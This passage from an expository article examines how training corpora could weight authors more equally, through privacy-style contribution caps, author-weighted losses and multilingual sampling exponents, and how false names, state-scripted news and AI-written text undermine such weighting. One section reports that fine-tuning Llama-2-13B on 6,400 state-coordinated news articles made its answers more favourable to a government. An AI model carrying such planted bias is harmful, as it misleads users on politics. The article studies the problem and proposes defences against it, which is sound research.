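The thousand occasional authors gain less than the ninety in the middle. Everyone who keeps all their text gains in the same proportion, and the ninety wrote more, so they get about 31 of the 43 percentage points that the ten authors lose. Each of the ninety still counts as much as 29 occasional authors. A lower cap or a smooth reweighting without a hard limit would narrow this gap.

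### Why privacy researchers limit each person

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that training would have turned out almost the same without some part of the data. In the user-level version, that part is everything one person contributed. Protecting single documents isn't enough, because the same secret may appear in many of a person's messages.

Suppose two datasets, d and d′, are identical except that one of them lacks all of one person's text. A training procedure A satisfies user-level differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

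Pr[A(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(d′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows for rare exceptions. Without those exceptions, one person's text can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.7 when ε is 1, and by nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the privacy guarantee strong when ε is at most 1 and reasonable when ε is at most 10.

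To meet this guarantee, developers limit how much one person's text can affect each training step, then add enough noise to hide whatever effect remains. Only the limit makes authors' influence more equal, because the noise has the same strength whoever wrote the text. But the limit alone doesn't protect privacy, since a model can memorise a phone number from a single message.

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, applied both steps to a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. In each round, their software picks people at random and calculates an update from each person's text, meaning a proposed change to the model's parameters. It then averages the updates, giving person k the weight

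w_k = min(n_k / ŵ, 1)

where n_k is the amount of text that person supplied and ŵ is the cap. The weight rises in proportion to the amount of text until it reaches 1, then stays there. With ŵ set to 400,000 tokens, the ten prolific authors and the ninety middling ones each get a weight of 1, and each occasional author gets 0.035. If each update is an average over the person's text, the three tiers have the same 7%, 67% and 26% shares as when the developer deletes the surplus. The developer can still train on all 5 million tokens by a prolific author, but they count for no more than 400,000 would.

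The software also clips each update, using

Δ_k · min(1, S / ‖Δ_k‖)

Here Δ_k is the update and ‖Δ_k‖ is its length, or how far it would move the parameters. Clipping halves an update that is twice as long as the threshold S and leaves any update shorter than S unchanged. This limits how far one author's text can move the parameters in one round, regardless of how much they wrote.

Clipping could make authors' influence less equal. Text that a model predicts badly tends to produce longer updates, so clipping may reduce the influence of people who write in a rare dialect more than that of people whose writing is more typical. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that clipping introduces bias, and say that the clipping bound S should ideally be large enough to leave nearly all updates intact. They need clipping because the amount of noise they add depends on the longest update that anyone could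 produce. A developer who adds no noise can cap the weights without clipping.

### How much of the cost comes from noise

McMahan and colleagues tested their method on Reddit posts by 763,430 users. The private model's first guess for the next word was right 17.49% of the time, against 17.62% for an ordinary model, but private training took about 60 times as much computation. (They estimated the private model's accuracy from a cheaper run with the same noise.)

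Noise caused nearly all of the extra computation. Private training used about 5,000 people per round instead of 100, and 4,980 rounds instead of 4,120. Averaging over more people reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy. With only 100 people per round, the necessary noise would have ruined the model. Clipping alone had little effect on training speed when the clipping bound S was in a suitable range.

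The experiment can't show how much a cap harms performance, because the ordinary model was also trained on capped data. The researchers had removed everyone with fewer than 1,600 tokens and cut everyone else's text to exactly 1,600, so all the remaining users had equal weight in both models. Removing the users with less text made processing faster but gave them no weight in either model.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) on 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron. Half of the senders had at most two emails in the collection, while one had 5,049. The researchers trained the model on 2, 5 or 10 randomly chosen emails per sender, with and without noise, and measured its perplexity on other emails. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

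| Emails per sender | Perplexity without noise | Perplexity with noise (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.00 | 30.13 |
| 5 | 19.88 | 28.74 |
| 10 | 19.53 | 28.51 |

In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of the same kind reached a perplexity of 19.05. Limiting each sender to ten emails therefore seems to have raised perplexity by about 0.5, and adding noise raised it by another 9. A limit of two emails raised it by about 4 even without noise.

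These figures don't isolate the harm caused by a cap. When a sender had too few emails, Chua and colleagues repeated some to reach the required number, so the experiment gave all senders equal weight instead of only limiting the prolific ones. They also stored a separate copy of an email for each recipient. Someone who wrote to 50 people at once had 50 nearly identical records, and discarding most of those would do little harm, but discarding most of 50 different emails could do more.

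Most of the harm from a cap may come from discarding text, and a developer can avoid much of that. Chua and colleagues also tried keeping all the text and drawing a new sample of a person's text each time that person was picked for training. They compared this with fixed samples on a set of book summaries, treating each book as a person. With ten summaries per book and no noise, fixed samples gave a perplexity of 25.62 and new samples gave 24.12, about the same as the 24.18 from ordinary fine-tuning. On the emails, new samples lowered perplexity from 19.53 to 18.64. The two methods also form batches differently, so sampling may not explain the whole improvement.

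In the invented corpus, the developer could draw a different 400,000 tokens from each prolific author on every pass through the data. After 13 passes, the model could have trained on everything those authors wrote without giving them any extra weight. A pretraining run of only one or two passes would benefit much less.

### Capping documents or sampling people

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, tested two ways of limiting each person's influence on a model with 350 million parameters, both with added noise. One caps the number of examples from each person before training, then trains on the remaining examples in random order. The other picks people at random for each step and averages the gradients from a few of each person's examples, so everyone picked has a similar influence on that step.

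The experiments used 136 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 708,241 examples from news articles on 8,759 websites. Each news website counted as one user, which has the drawbacks described earlier. Picking users worked at least as well as capping in every Stack Overflow test and in many of the news tests. Models fine-tuned with either method did better than the model without fine-tuning.

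With a fixed amount of computation, it was better to include more people in each step, up to about 512, before using more than one example from each. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to spread influence widely, but it may not hold without noise, because part of the benefit of including more people is that each person needs less noise to hide their contribution.

Capping the data in advance is easier to put into practice. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that it requires no changes to the training software, whereas the best-known libraries for private training don't support sampling by person. They also consider the strongest privacy guarantees impractical for large language models at present. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (2025), Ganesh and Charles say they studied only fine-tuning partly because privately training a complete large model might take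 too much computation. That objection applies to the noise added for privacy. A cap that only deletes surplus text adds no work to training, so developers could use one in pretraining if they knew who the prolific authors were.

### Documents with several authors

A cap is simple to apply when every document has one author, because the developer can trim each person's work separately. When documents have joint authors, keeping one can rule out keeping another. For example, if the cap is one paper per person and the three papers are by Ana and Ben, Ben and Chloe, and Chloe and Dev, the developer can keep either Ben and Chloe's paper or both of the others.

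Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues studied this problem in *It's My Data Too* (2025), using 1.9 million abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Each abstract counted towards the cap of each of its authors. They proved that finding the largest set of documents under a cap is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases exactly in a reasonable time. With a cap of one, the task is equivalent to the classic hard problem of choosing as many points in a network as possible without choosing two that are connected. The points are papers, and two papers are connected if they share an author.

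A greedy method came very close to the best answer. It sorts the papers from fewest authors to most, goes through the list once, and keeps a paper if none of its authors has reached the cap.

| Cap per author | Abstracts the greedy method kept | Largest possible set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370,019 | 374,663 |
| 3 | 475,831 | 482,128 |

The greedy method kept about 98.7% of the largest possible set. Ganesh and colleagues found the exact maximum with an optimisation program, which couldn't finish for caps above three. Even the largest set under a cap of two contains only about a fifth of the dataset, because a paper with five authors counts towards five people's caps.

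Any method that tries to keep as many papers as possible favours those with few authors, because ten solo papers use up as much of the authors' limits as one paper by ten people. To measure the effect of this bias, Ganesh and colleagues trained one small model on the abstracts that the greedy method had kept and another on the same number chosen at random, with equal noise. The model trained on the greedy selection had a noticeably higher loss. The difference was comparable to the effect of dividing ε by at least 1.4, which requires more noise.

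The likely reason is that abstracts by larger teams make better training text. A model trained only on papers with more authors than the median did at least as well as one trained on a random selection. The larger-team papers were unrepresentative too, so a mismatch between the training and test papers can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also tried alternating between papers with few and many authors. This reduced the bias but kept fewer papers, and a smaller dataset needs more noise for the same privacy. On the arXiv abstracts, keeping as many papers as possible worked best at every privacy level they tested. Without noise, losing some papers would do less harm, so a developer interested only in equality might reasonably accept a smaller dataset to reduce the bias.

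Counting a document in full against every author can also hurt people who write little. Suppose a student's only paper was written with a supervisor who has also published two solo papers. Under a cap of two, the greedy method keeps the solo papers first and drops the joint one, leaving the student with no weight. The same rule would probably remove most of Wikipedia, since the most active editors have worked on a huge number of pages and the cap would allow only a few pages per editor.

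Privacy researchers are this strict because a document can expose anyone connected with it. If the goal is equal influence, dividing a document among its authors makes more sense. A 1,000-token abstract by five people would use 200 tokens of each person's cap. If records show who wrote which sentences, the developer could divide the document that way instead. When one author reaches the cap, the developer could reduce the document's weight rather than delete it, so that the co-authors keep their shares.

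A developer who needs the strict version will find the greedy method slow on huge datasets, because it handles documents one at a time. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that can run on many machines at once. In each round, the software selects documents for each author still under the cap, and keeps those selected for all of their authors. It can also give different authors different caps. The paper includes no experiments, so the method's effect on a trained model is unknown.

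### Choosing the cap

In privacy research, the best cap balances lost text against added noise. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that a tight cap distorts the results by removing data from the most prolific contributors, while a loose cap requires more noise to hide them. Researchers can calculate a good compromise for simple statistics. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a method for counts that is guaranteed to come within a factor of two of the best choice when the list of categories is fixed.

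Training a large model several times to compare caps takes a lot of compute, so Charles and colleagues looked for a rule that developers could apply before training. They recommend setting the cap at the median number of examples per person, which was about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on the news sites. This cap discards at least two thirds of the Stack Overflow examples and four fifths of the news examples.

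This rule is a poor guide for a developer who adds no noise. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) helps to show why. It works out how best to limit people's contributions when publishing a single average. The method ranks people by how many values they supplied, then lets nobody affect the total by more than the person ranked 2/ε (rounded up) could. That is the 20th most prolific person if ε is 0.1, and the most prolific person if ε is 2 or more, in which case the method limits nobody. The formula is for averages and doesn't carry over directly to language models, but it illustrates how the privacy case for a cap disappears as the need for noise does. A cap intended to make authors more equal therefore needs its own target.

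The developer needs only the authors' token counts to calculate, before training, how much equality each cap would achieve. The options for the invented corpus are below.

| Cap per author | Tokens left | Weight of the 10 prolific authors | Weight of the 1,000 occasional authors | Effective number of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 50% | 14% | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 million | 17% | 23% | 146 |
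| 400,000 | 54 million | 7% | 26% | 180 |
| 100,000 | 24 million | 4% | 58% | 482 |
| 14,000 (the median) | 15.4 million | 0.9% | 91% | 1,100 |

Lowering the cap from 1,000,000 to 400,000 tokens removes only another 6 million tokens and cuts the ten authors' share by more than half. Lowering it to 100,000 removes a further 30 million, because the cap then also affects the ninety middling authors. A cap of 400,000 is a sensible choice for this corpus if the aim is to stop a few people from dominating. The median cap achieves full equality here, but only because 1,000 of the 1,100 authors wrote the same amount. It also discards 85% of the text, so reweighting would be a better way to make authors fully equal.

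In a real corpus, the median can be far too low to use as a cap. Most authors in the Reddit sample described earlier contributed only once, so capping at the median would leave one post or comment per person.

A developer could also start from the largest share that any one person should have. The cap then has to allow for the shrinking of the corpus. To hold everyone in the example to 1%, it might seem enough to set the cap at 1% of the original 100 million tokens. But that leaves only 60 million tokens, of which each prolific author still has 1.7%. The correct cap c satisfies

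c = 0.01 × (50 million + 10c)

because the other 1,090 authors keep their 50 million tokens and the ten prolific ones keep c each. The answer is about 556,000 tokens. This limits people only if the labels are right, since someone who writes under ten names gets ten caps.

The cap should count tokens rather than documents because documents vary so much in length. Under a limit of ten documents, a novelist could contribute a million words and a forum user a few hundred. Chua and colleagues found that keeping each sender's ten longest emails gave slightly better results than keeping ten random ones, but the longest emails also contained 14% more text on average.

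## Weighting the loss by author

A cap limits the influence of the most prolific authors, but moderately prolific authors can still have far more influence than occasional ones. A developer can narrow such gaps by making each author's weight grow less than proportionally with how much they wrote. Developers of multilingual models have long weighted languages this way, and their results are the best available guide to how this weighting would affect authors.

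### From equal tokens to equal authors

If author a wrote n_a tokens, and the model's average loss on them is L_a, the objective is

L = Σ_a w_a · L_a, where w_a = n_a^α / Σ_b n_b^α

Setting the exponent α to 1 gives the token-weighted loss. Setting it to 0 makes n_a^α equal to 1 for every author, which gives the author-balanced loss. In between, an author who wrote 100 times as much as another gets 100^α times the weight, or 10 times if α is 0.5. These are the results for the invented corpus.

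| α | Weight of the 10 prolific authors | Weight of the 90 middling authors | Weight of the 1,000 occasional authors | Weight of one prolific author relative to one occasional author | Effective number of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 14% | 357 | 38 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 37% | 39% | 61 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 29% | 60% | 19 | 390 |
| 0.3 | 4% | 19% | 77% | 6 | 845 |
| 0 | 1% | 8% | 91% | 1 | 1,100 |

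At α = 0.5, a middling author counts as much as about five occasional ones. In the "soda" and "pop" example, an ideal model's probability for "soda" falls from 50.4% to 11.6% at α = 0.5, and to 1% at α = 0.

Any exponent below 1, including 0 (full equal weighting), requires a token count for every author. Labelling mistakes do less damage at intermediate exponents than at 0, but the effect is still large. Splitting one prolific author's text across 100 names multiplies that person's share by 9 at α = 0.5 (from 1.1% to 10.3%), compared with 92 at α = 0.

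The most plausible reason to use an intermediate exponent is practical, since it might achieve much of the benefit of equal weights with only a small part of the drawbacks.

### Drawing authors or multiplying losses

There are two ways to apply the weights. The first changes which text the model trains on. The software draws an author with probability w_a, then takes a random passage of fixed length from that author's work, and every token in it counts the same. The second leaves the sampling alone, so a token by author a comes up with probability n_a/N, and multiplies the loss on that token by

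m_a = w_a / (n_a / N)

In the invented corpus, the multiplier at α = 0 is 6.5 for an occasional author, 0.23 for a middling one and 0.018 for a prolific one.

Since (n_a/N) · m_a = w_a, multiplying the losses and changing the sampling push the model in the same direction on average. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved this for any division of the data into groups. They also proved that multiplying the losses makes individual training steps at least as noisy as changing the sampling does, and that the difference in noise grows as the weights become more equal.

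The invented corpus shows why. In a typical batch at α = 0, occasional authors supply 14% of the tokens but 91% of the weight, so each step depends mostly on a seventh of the batch. If tokens by different authors produce gradients of about the same size, multiplying the losses raises the average squared gradient by a factor of

V = Σ_a w_a · m_a

which is 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 5.9 at α = 0. To get steps as steady as those from drawing authors, the developer would need batches about six times as large. The factor depends heavily on the smallest contributors. If half of the authors had written only 100 tokens each, and the average author still wrote 91,000, V would be over 450 at α = 0.

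Li and colleagues measured gradient noise in a translation model trained on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of the gradient's length from batch to batch was 0.62 when they sampled the Romanian pairs more often and 2.25 when they multiplied the loss on those pairs instead. The model also learned Romanian faster with more frequent sampling, although both methods reached the same loss after enough training. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives the same explanation for why repeating examples is more stable than raising their weights.

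The drawback of faster learning is overfitting. When Li and colleagues paired Romanian with French and drew Romanian very often, the model's predictions on new Romanian text began to get worse while it was still improving on French. This risk is much greater for an author who wrote a few pages than for a language with 600,000 sentences.

A developer can also combine the methods by drawing authors with probability q_a and multiplying their losses by w_a/q_a. For example, drawing authors at α = 0.5 and using multipliers to reach the α = 0 weighting reduces V from 5.9 to 1.4. In a run of 100 million tokens, the model would then train on each occasional author's text about 4.3 times, instead of 6.5 times with sampling alone.

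### Several authors in one training sequence

Models usually train on fixed-length sequences, often several thousand tokens long. The software packs short documents end to end to fill them, which can interfere with both methods.

If the software draws authors with equal probability and adds one whole document by each to the sequence, an author of 50,000-token reports gets 500 times the weight of an author of 100-token comments. Passages of fixed length avoid this problem for people who wrote enough, but a single comment can't fill a sequence, and repeating it 40 times in a row would mostly teach the model to copy. The software can instead let the length of a draw vary and correct for it by drawing author a with probability proportional to w_a/ℓ_a, where ℓ_a is the average number of tokens that a draw from that author adds.

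If the developer multiplies losses instead, a packed sequence may contain five authors with five different multipliers, so the software has to store a multiplier for every token. It should then divide the summed loss by the number of tokens, which works because the multipliers average 1 across the corpus. Dividing by the sum of the multipliers, as a weighted average normally does, would undo the weighting if done separately for each sequence. A sequence written entirely by a prolific author, with multipliers of 0.018, would count as much as one written entirely by an occasional author, with multipliers of 6.5.

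### Evidence from languages

Developers of multilingual models use the same formula with languages in place of authors, since the web contains far more English than Swahili. They often describe it with a "temperature" T equal to 1/α, which is unrelated to the temperature setting for a model's output. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that published models used, which correspond to an α of 0.7 for mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google, and 0.3 for its successors XLM-R and mT5.

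The choice of exponent still varies. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) uses about 0.83 for English and ten Southeast Asian languages, which only lowers English from 94.3% of the data to 89.7%. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.3, which gives English 19% of the training text in a mixture of 12 languages, 10% with 50 languages and 6% with 200. The exponent fixes the ratio between any two groups, but each group's share also depends on how many other groups there are. The same would be true of authors. Adding a million people with one comment each to a corpus would reduce everyone else's share, and a lower exponent would make the reduction larger.

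*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares three exponents in small models trained on about 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for five of the languages.

| Language | α = 1 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.37 | 7.47 | 8.42 |
| Russian | 5.68 | 5.86 | 6.01 |
| Arabic | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.88 |
| Bulgarian | 6.59 | 6.30 | 5.92 |
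| Lowest-resource language tested | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.22 |

An exponent of 0.7 improved results for the lowest-resource language about half as much as 0.3 did, and harmed English about a tenth as much. This supports using moderate exponents in practice, although Russian lost more than half as much at 0.7 as at 0.3. The Gamayun team kept α at 1 because it cared most about English and Russian.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili, whose web text ranged from 2.7 trillion tokens down to 1 billion. Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 cut the loss on Swahili from 4.09 to 3.12 and raised the loss on English from 2.67 to 2.91. Lowering α further, until the weights were almost equal, cut the loss on Swahili by only another 0.11 and raised the loss on English by another 0.11. The loss on Chinese, however, kept falling substantially, from 3.14 to 2.76.

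Equal weights may not be the best choice even for a developer who cares about every language equally. In *XDoGE*, Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) trained models on six languages with equal weights, which meant repeating the Galician text up to 450 times. They also trained models with more weight on languages whose text helps the model learn the others, and these models did better in many of the languages.

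### What spreading the weight can cost

Differences in loss can understate the harm to other abilities. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They kept English at 40% of the data and changed only how they divided the rest. When they divided it among 25 other languages in proportion to their size, the models averaged 50.1% on English tests. When they set α to about 0.3, the models averaged 43.2%, although the loss on English text was almost identical (2.678 and 2.675).

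Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get less text when α is low. But the English loss did not rise, which weakens this explanation of the test scores. They also found that, with α at 0.3, adding more small languages raised the average loss on the other non-English languages by up to about 0.1, which they attribute to the poorer quality of the text in very small languages. Weighting authors carries a similar risk. Accounts that posted once include spammers and abandoned test pages, and a low exponent would raise their weight along with that of genuine occasional writers.

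Larger models seem to suffer less harm. Dag and colleagues compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which store many sub-networks and use only one of them for each token in a given layer. They expanded the training mixture from 12 languages to 200 without changing the amount of text in each of the original 12. The loss on those 12 rose by 0.080 in the ordinary models but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts, which need about the same computation per token.

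Even so, an average can hide languages that did worse. In another of their comparisons, going from 50 languages to 200 required 1.92 times as much computation to restore the average loss on the original 50, but 32 of those languages still had a higher loss than before. Restoring all 50 took 2.32 times the original computation.

Another way to limit the drawbacks is to change α during training, but researchers disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting at 0.2 and switching to 1 halfway through. Their loss was 2.75 on English and 2.94 on Swahili, so Swahili did better than at any fixed exponent they tried, while English did slightly worse. In *mmBERT*, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) instead lowered α from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 and added more than 1,700 small languages only in the last 100 billion tokens. They wanted to avoid repeating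 scarce text many times, and expected the model to learn a new language quickly once it knew related ones.

Li and colleagues tested both directions on translation, and starting with the more equal weights worked better. But mmBERT learns to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, and it was trained on far more languages than their models were, so their test doesn't show which schedule would suit millions of authors.

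Authors also differ from languages, so these exponents are at best a rough guide. A model can learn very little Swahili from English text, but it can learn most of what it needs to predict an occasional English writer from other English writers. Raising occasional writers' weight would therefore probably lower their loss less than it did for Swahili, and raise prolific writers' loss less than it did for English.

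### Equal and size-weighted averaging in federated learning

Federated learning trains a model on many people's devices without collecting their text in one place. Each device calculates an update from its owner's text, and a central server averages the updates. If Δ_k is the update from person k, who supplied n_k of the N tokens, and there are K people, the server can use either

size-weighted average = Σ_k (n_k / N) · Δ_k

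equal average = Σ_k (1 / K) · Δ_k

Standard federated averaging weights each person's update by how much text they have. If each update is a single gradient averaged over all of that person's text, this matches α = 1 exactly, and weighting all updates equally matches α = 0. The capped weights that McMahan and colleagues used for their private next-word model lie between the two.

The match no longer holds when devices take several training steps before reporting back, as they usually do to save communication. Suppose each device goes through its owner's text once, in batches of 1,000 tokens. A prolific author from the invented corpus takes 5,000 steps and an occasional one takes 14. As long as the steps point in roughly the same direction, the prolific author's update is about 357 times as long, so the equal average behaves more like α = 1. The size-weighted average counts the amount of text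 twice and behaves more like α = 2, which would give the ten prolific authors 94% of the influence. The real effect would be smaller, because updates stop growing once the model fits the local text. A developer who wants people to count equally should use the equal average and have every device take the same number of steps.

### How close anyone has come

It is unclear whether any developer has pretrained a large language model with an author-balanced loss. The privacy experiments described earlier are among the nearest examples, but McMahan et al. used a small next-word model, and Chua et al. and Charles et al. only fine-tuned existing models.

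The style model by Huertas-Tato and colleagues comes closest in its sampling. They treated each author, rather than each document, as one data point and drew texts at random from that author's work, so prolific authors got no extra weight. But they trained the model to recognise authors, not to predict the next token, and left out anyone with 16 texts or fewer. They also gave their four sources equal weight, so each of the 1,270 Project Gutenberg authors came up about 41 times as often as each of the 52,465 Twitter users.

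None of these experiments varied α while holding everything else fixed. Stack Exchange would be a good source of data for this test, since every post there has a username. A developer could train small models on the same posts with several values of α, then compare their losses on new posts by prolific and occasional users.

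## Handling coordinated publishers, multiple accounts and AI-written text

People can deliberately split their writing across many names by opening more accounts, which has the same effect as the labelling mistake described earlier. They gain most from this under an author-balanced loss, because that method helps occasional writers most and they are posing as many of them.

### Why counting people invites false names

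Online votes have the same problem when organisers can't check who is behind an account. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) study voting rules that meet two conditions: nobody gains by repeating their vote under another name, and nobody gets a worse result by voting than by abstaining. They prove that under any such rule a repeated vote never changes the result. Suppose Ana votes, then votes the same way again from a second account. By the first condition, she can't prefer the new result to the old one. By the second, if the extra vote came from a different person with the same preferences, that person couldn't prefer the old result to the new one. Since their preferences are the same, the two results must be the same.

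The rule can't distinguish a false Ben from a real one, so it must also ignore real people who agree with Ana. A million supporters of one option then count no more than one supporter of another, and the rule can only choose between the two by favouring one in advance. Random choices can remove this favouritism. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a 2008 result by Conitzer, who allowed such choices and made a slightly stricter demand about false names. In the rules that remain, however, a coin toss decides between two options unless the voters are unanimous.

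These theorems don't strictly apply to a training corpus, which blends many people's habits instead of selecting one winner. The dilemma still carries over, because any rule that gives a thousand people who write alike more influence than one person also gives more influence to one person who passes for a thousand.

Developers can still choose a weighting that makes it harder to gain influence by using false names. The table shows what a new publisher would need to get 10% of the total weight in the invented corpus of 1,100 authors.

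| Weighting | Names needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token-weighted loss | 1 | 11.1 million |
| Contribution cap of 400,000 tokens | 15 | 6 million |
| Author-balanced loss | 123 | 12,300 (100 per name) |

Equal weighting cuts the amount of text needed by a factor of about 900, while the cap cuts it by less than half and also requires 15 names.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) identifies 18 websites that send their advertising income to the same account and contain over 290,000 posts, mostly machine-written. Each site credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. In a corpus with a million other authors, an author-balanced loss would give these 18 names about 0.002% of the weight, far less than they would get if text were weighted by volume. But inventing names can take little effort, and if the owner used a new one for every post, the same text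 would get over 22%.

### State-scripted news

Coordinated publishers can spread the same text without false names by getting real outlets to print it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They compared runs of five words and found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The match rate reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

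They then trained an open model, Llama-2-13B, on additional state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

The evidence on commercial models is less direct, because their developers don't publish the training data. When Waight and colleagues gave these models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models completed 3–10% of them correctly, at least as often as phrases from the general web. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in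 the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This correlation could partly reflect other differences in what people write in each language.

In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, on the politics site Good Authority, the researchers say that none of their six studies proves the claim on its own. They warn that recently added documents influence a model more than others do, so 6,400 articles scattered through a full pretraining run would probably have a smaller effect than in their experiment. They have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models, although they expect some to try. They repeated their analyses on newer models and got similar results.

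A cap per website is a poor defence against this sort of publishing. If 500 outlets each print a script once, none comes near the cap, and the bylines may name 500 different reporters. Waight and colleagues found the text by its wording, a method that works wherever the text appears. A developer could similarly treat all documents that share long passages as the work of one author and cap the whole group. This would also catch a scripted passage inside an otherwise original article.

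The cap would have to be strict, because the scripted text is concentrated in a few subjects. On a political topic where scripted text has a 24% share, a cap of 1% of all Chinese documents would lower that share only to about 16%. A cap of 0.1% would lower it to about 2%.

Matching by wording has its own errors. Waight and colleagues had collections of state media to compare against, but a developer without such a collection would also group people who quote the same law or speech, including critics who quote a script to rebut it.

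### How much of the web AI now writes

A publisher can avoid matches by having a language model reword each copy, and AI-written text is already common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. After correcting for detection errors, it estimates that AI had written or edited about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text in August 2026. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English.

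Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, although it used one of the same detectors. The detector flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from 2021, but 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the other study. This suggests Pew used a stricter setting, which would miss more AI text. Pew did not correct for these misses.

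AI-written text is more common among new pages. Pew found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, estimates that about 50% of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated, a share that has changed little since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles now mix human and AI writing, so classifying each article as one or the other is imprecise.

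### How reliably software can detect it

The best detectors make very few mistakes on English text that is entirely human or entirely AI. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. But at Pangram's list price, checking the 38.8 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 would cost about $14.6 billion.

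Affordable detectors are much worse, especially on text by recent models. Using a free detector called Binoculars, He and Govindan estimated that 20.9% of the English-language sites archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written, which they consider a lower bound. When they generated seven test sites with each of several new models, their method missed every site by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

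The errors also affect some human writers more than others. Open Pangram, a free detector related to the commercial one, wrongly flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages. It also detected only 36% of AI text in a test on languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues can allow for these errors when they estimate a total, but a developer who deleted every flagged page would lose more than a quarter of human-written bilingual pages.

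### Whom AI-written text should count for

If someone asks a chatbot to turn their opinion into an essay, a developer could attribute the essay to the chatbot, the person or nobody.

If all text by one chatbot shared a single author's weight, the essay would count for practically nothing in a corpus with millions of authors. Developers could partly apply this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts that Desai and colleagues generated with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for no more than 35% of those from other companies' models. Excluding AI text is simpler and has nearly the same effect. It would also help stop new models from imitating old ones, a risk that Visokay and colleagues raise. Either rule would leave out the views of people who rely on a chatbot to write in a second language.

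Counting the essay as the person's own avoids this problem, and an author-balanced loss would stop them from gaining more weight in training by generating a thousand more essays. But the developer has to know who the person is, and a page's byline may be fictitious, like those on the 18 websites.

A compromise is to credit a text to a person only if its ideas are theirs. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could judge the source of a text's ideas separately from the source of its wording. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised human ideas in 99% of texts that combined them with AI prose, but it also attributed about 11% of fully AI-generated texts to human ideas. Crediting people for their ideas seems the fairest rule for deciding whose opinions count, but it can't keep AI style out of training, because a model that learns to predict a text learns its wording along with its argument.

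### What the defences cost honest writers

Verifying identities would stop one person from counting as several authors, but it would not stop a government from gaining extra influence by giving scripts to real reporters. It would also come too late for most text already on the web. Anonymous writers would have to reveal themselves to whoever ran the checks or accept less weight, and newcomers would have to prove who they are before their first page counted.

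If the cap grows with an author's track record, people have to wait to gain influence through new accounts, but they don't have to show identity documents. For example, a developer could allow each account 10,000 tokens for every month since it opened, up to 400,000. Someone who opened 100 accounts a month before the crawl could then contribute at most 1 million tokens through them, instead of the 40 million that a flat cap of 400,000 would allow. Most newcomers would lose little, since few write 10,000 tokens in their first month, but a new author who posted a 50,000-token book would lose four fifths of it. People who change pseudonyms for safety would return to the lowest cap each time.

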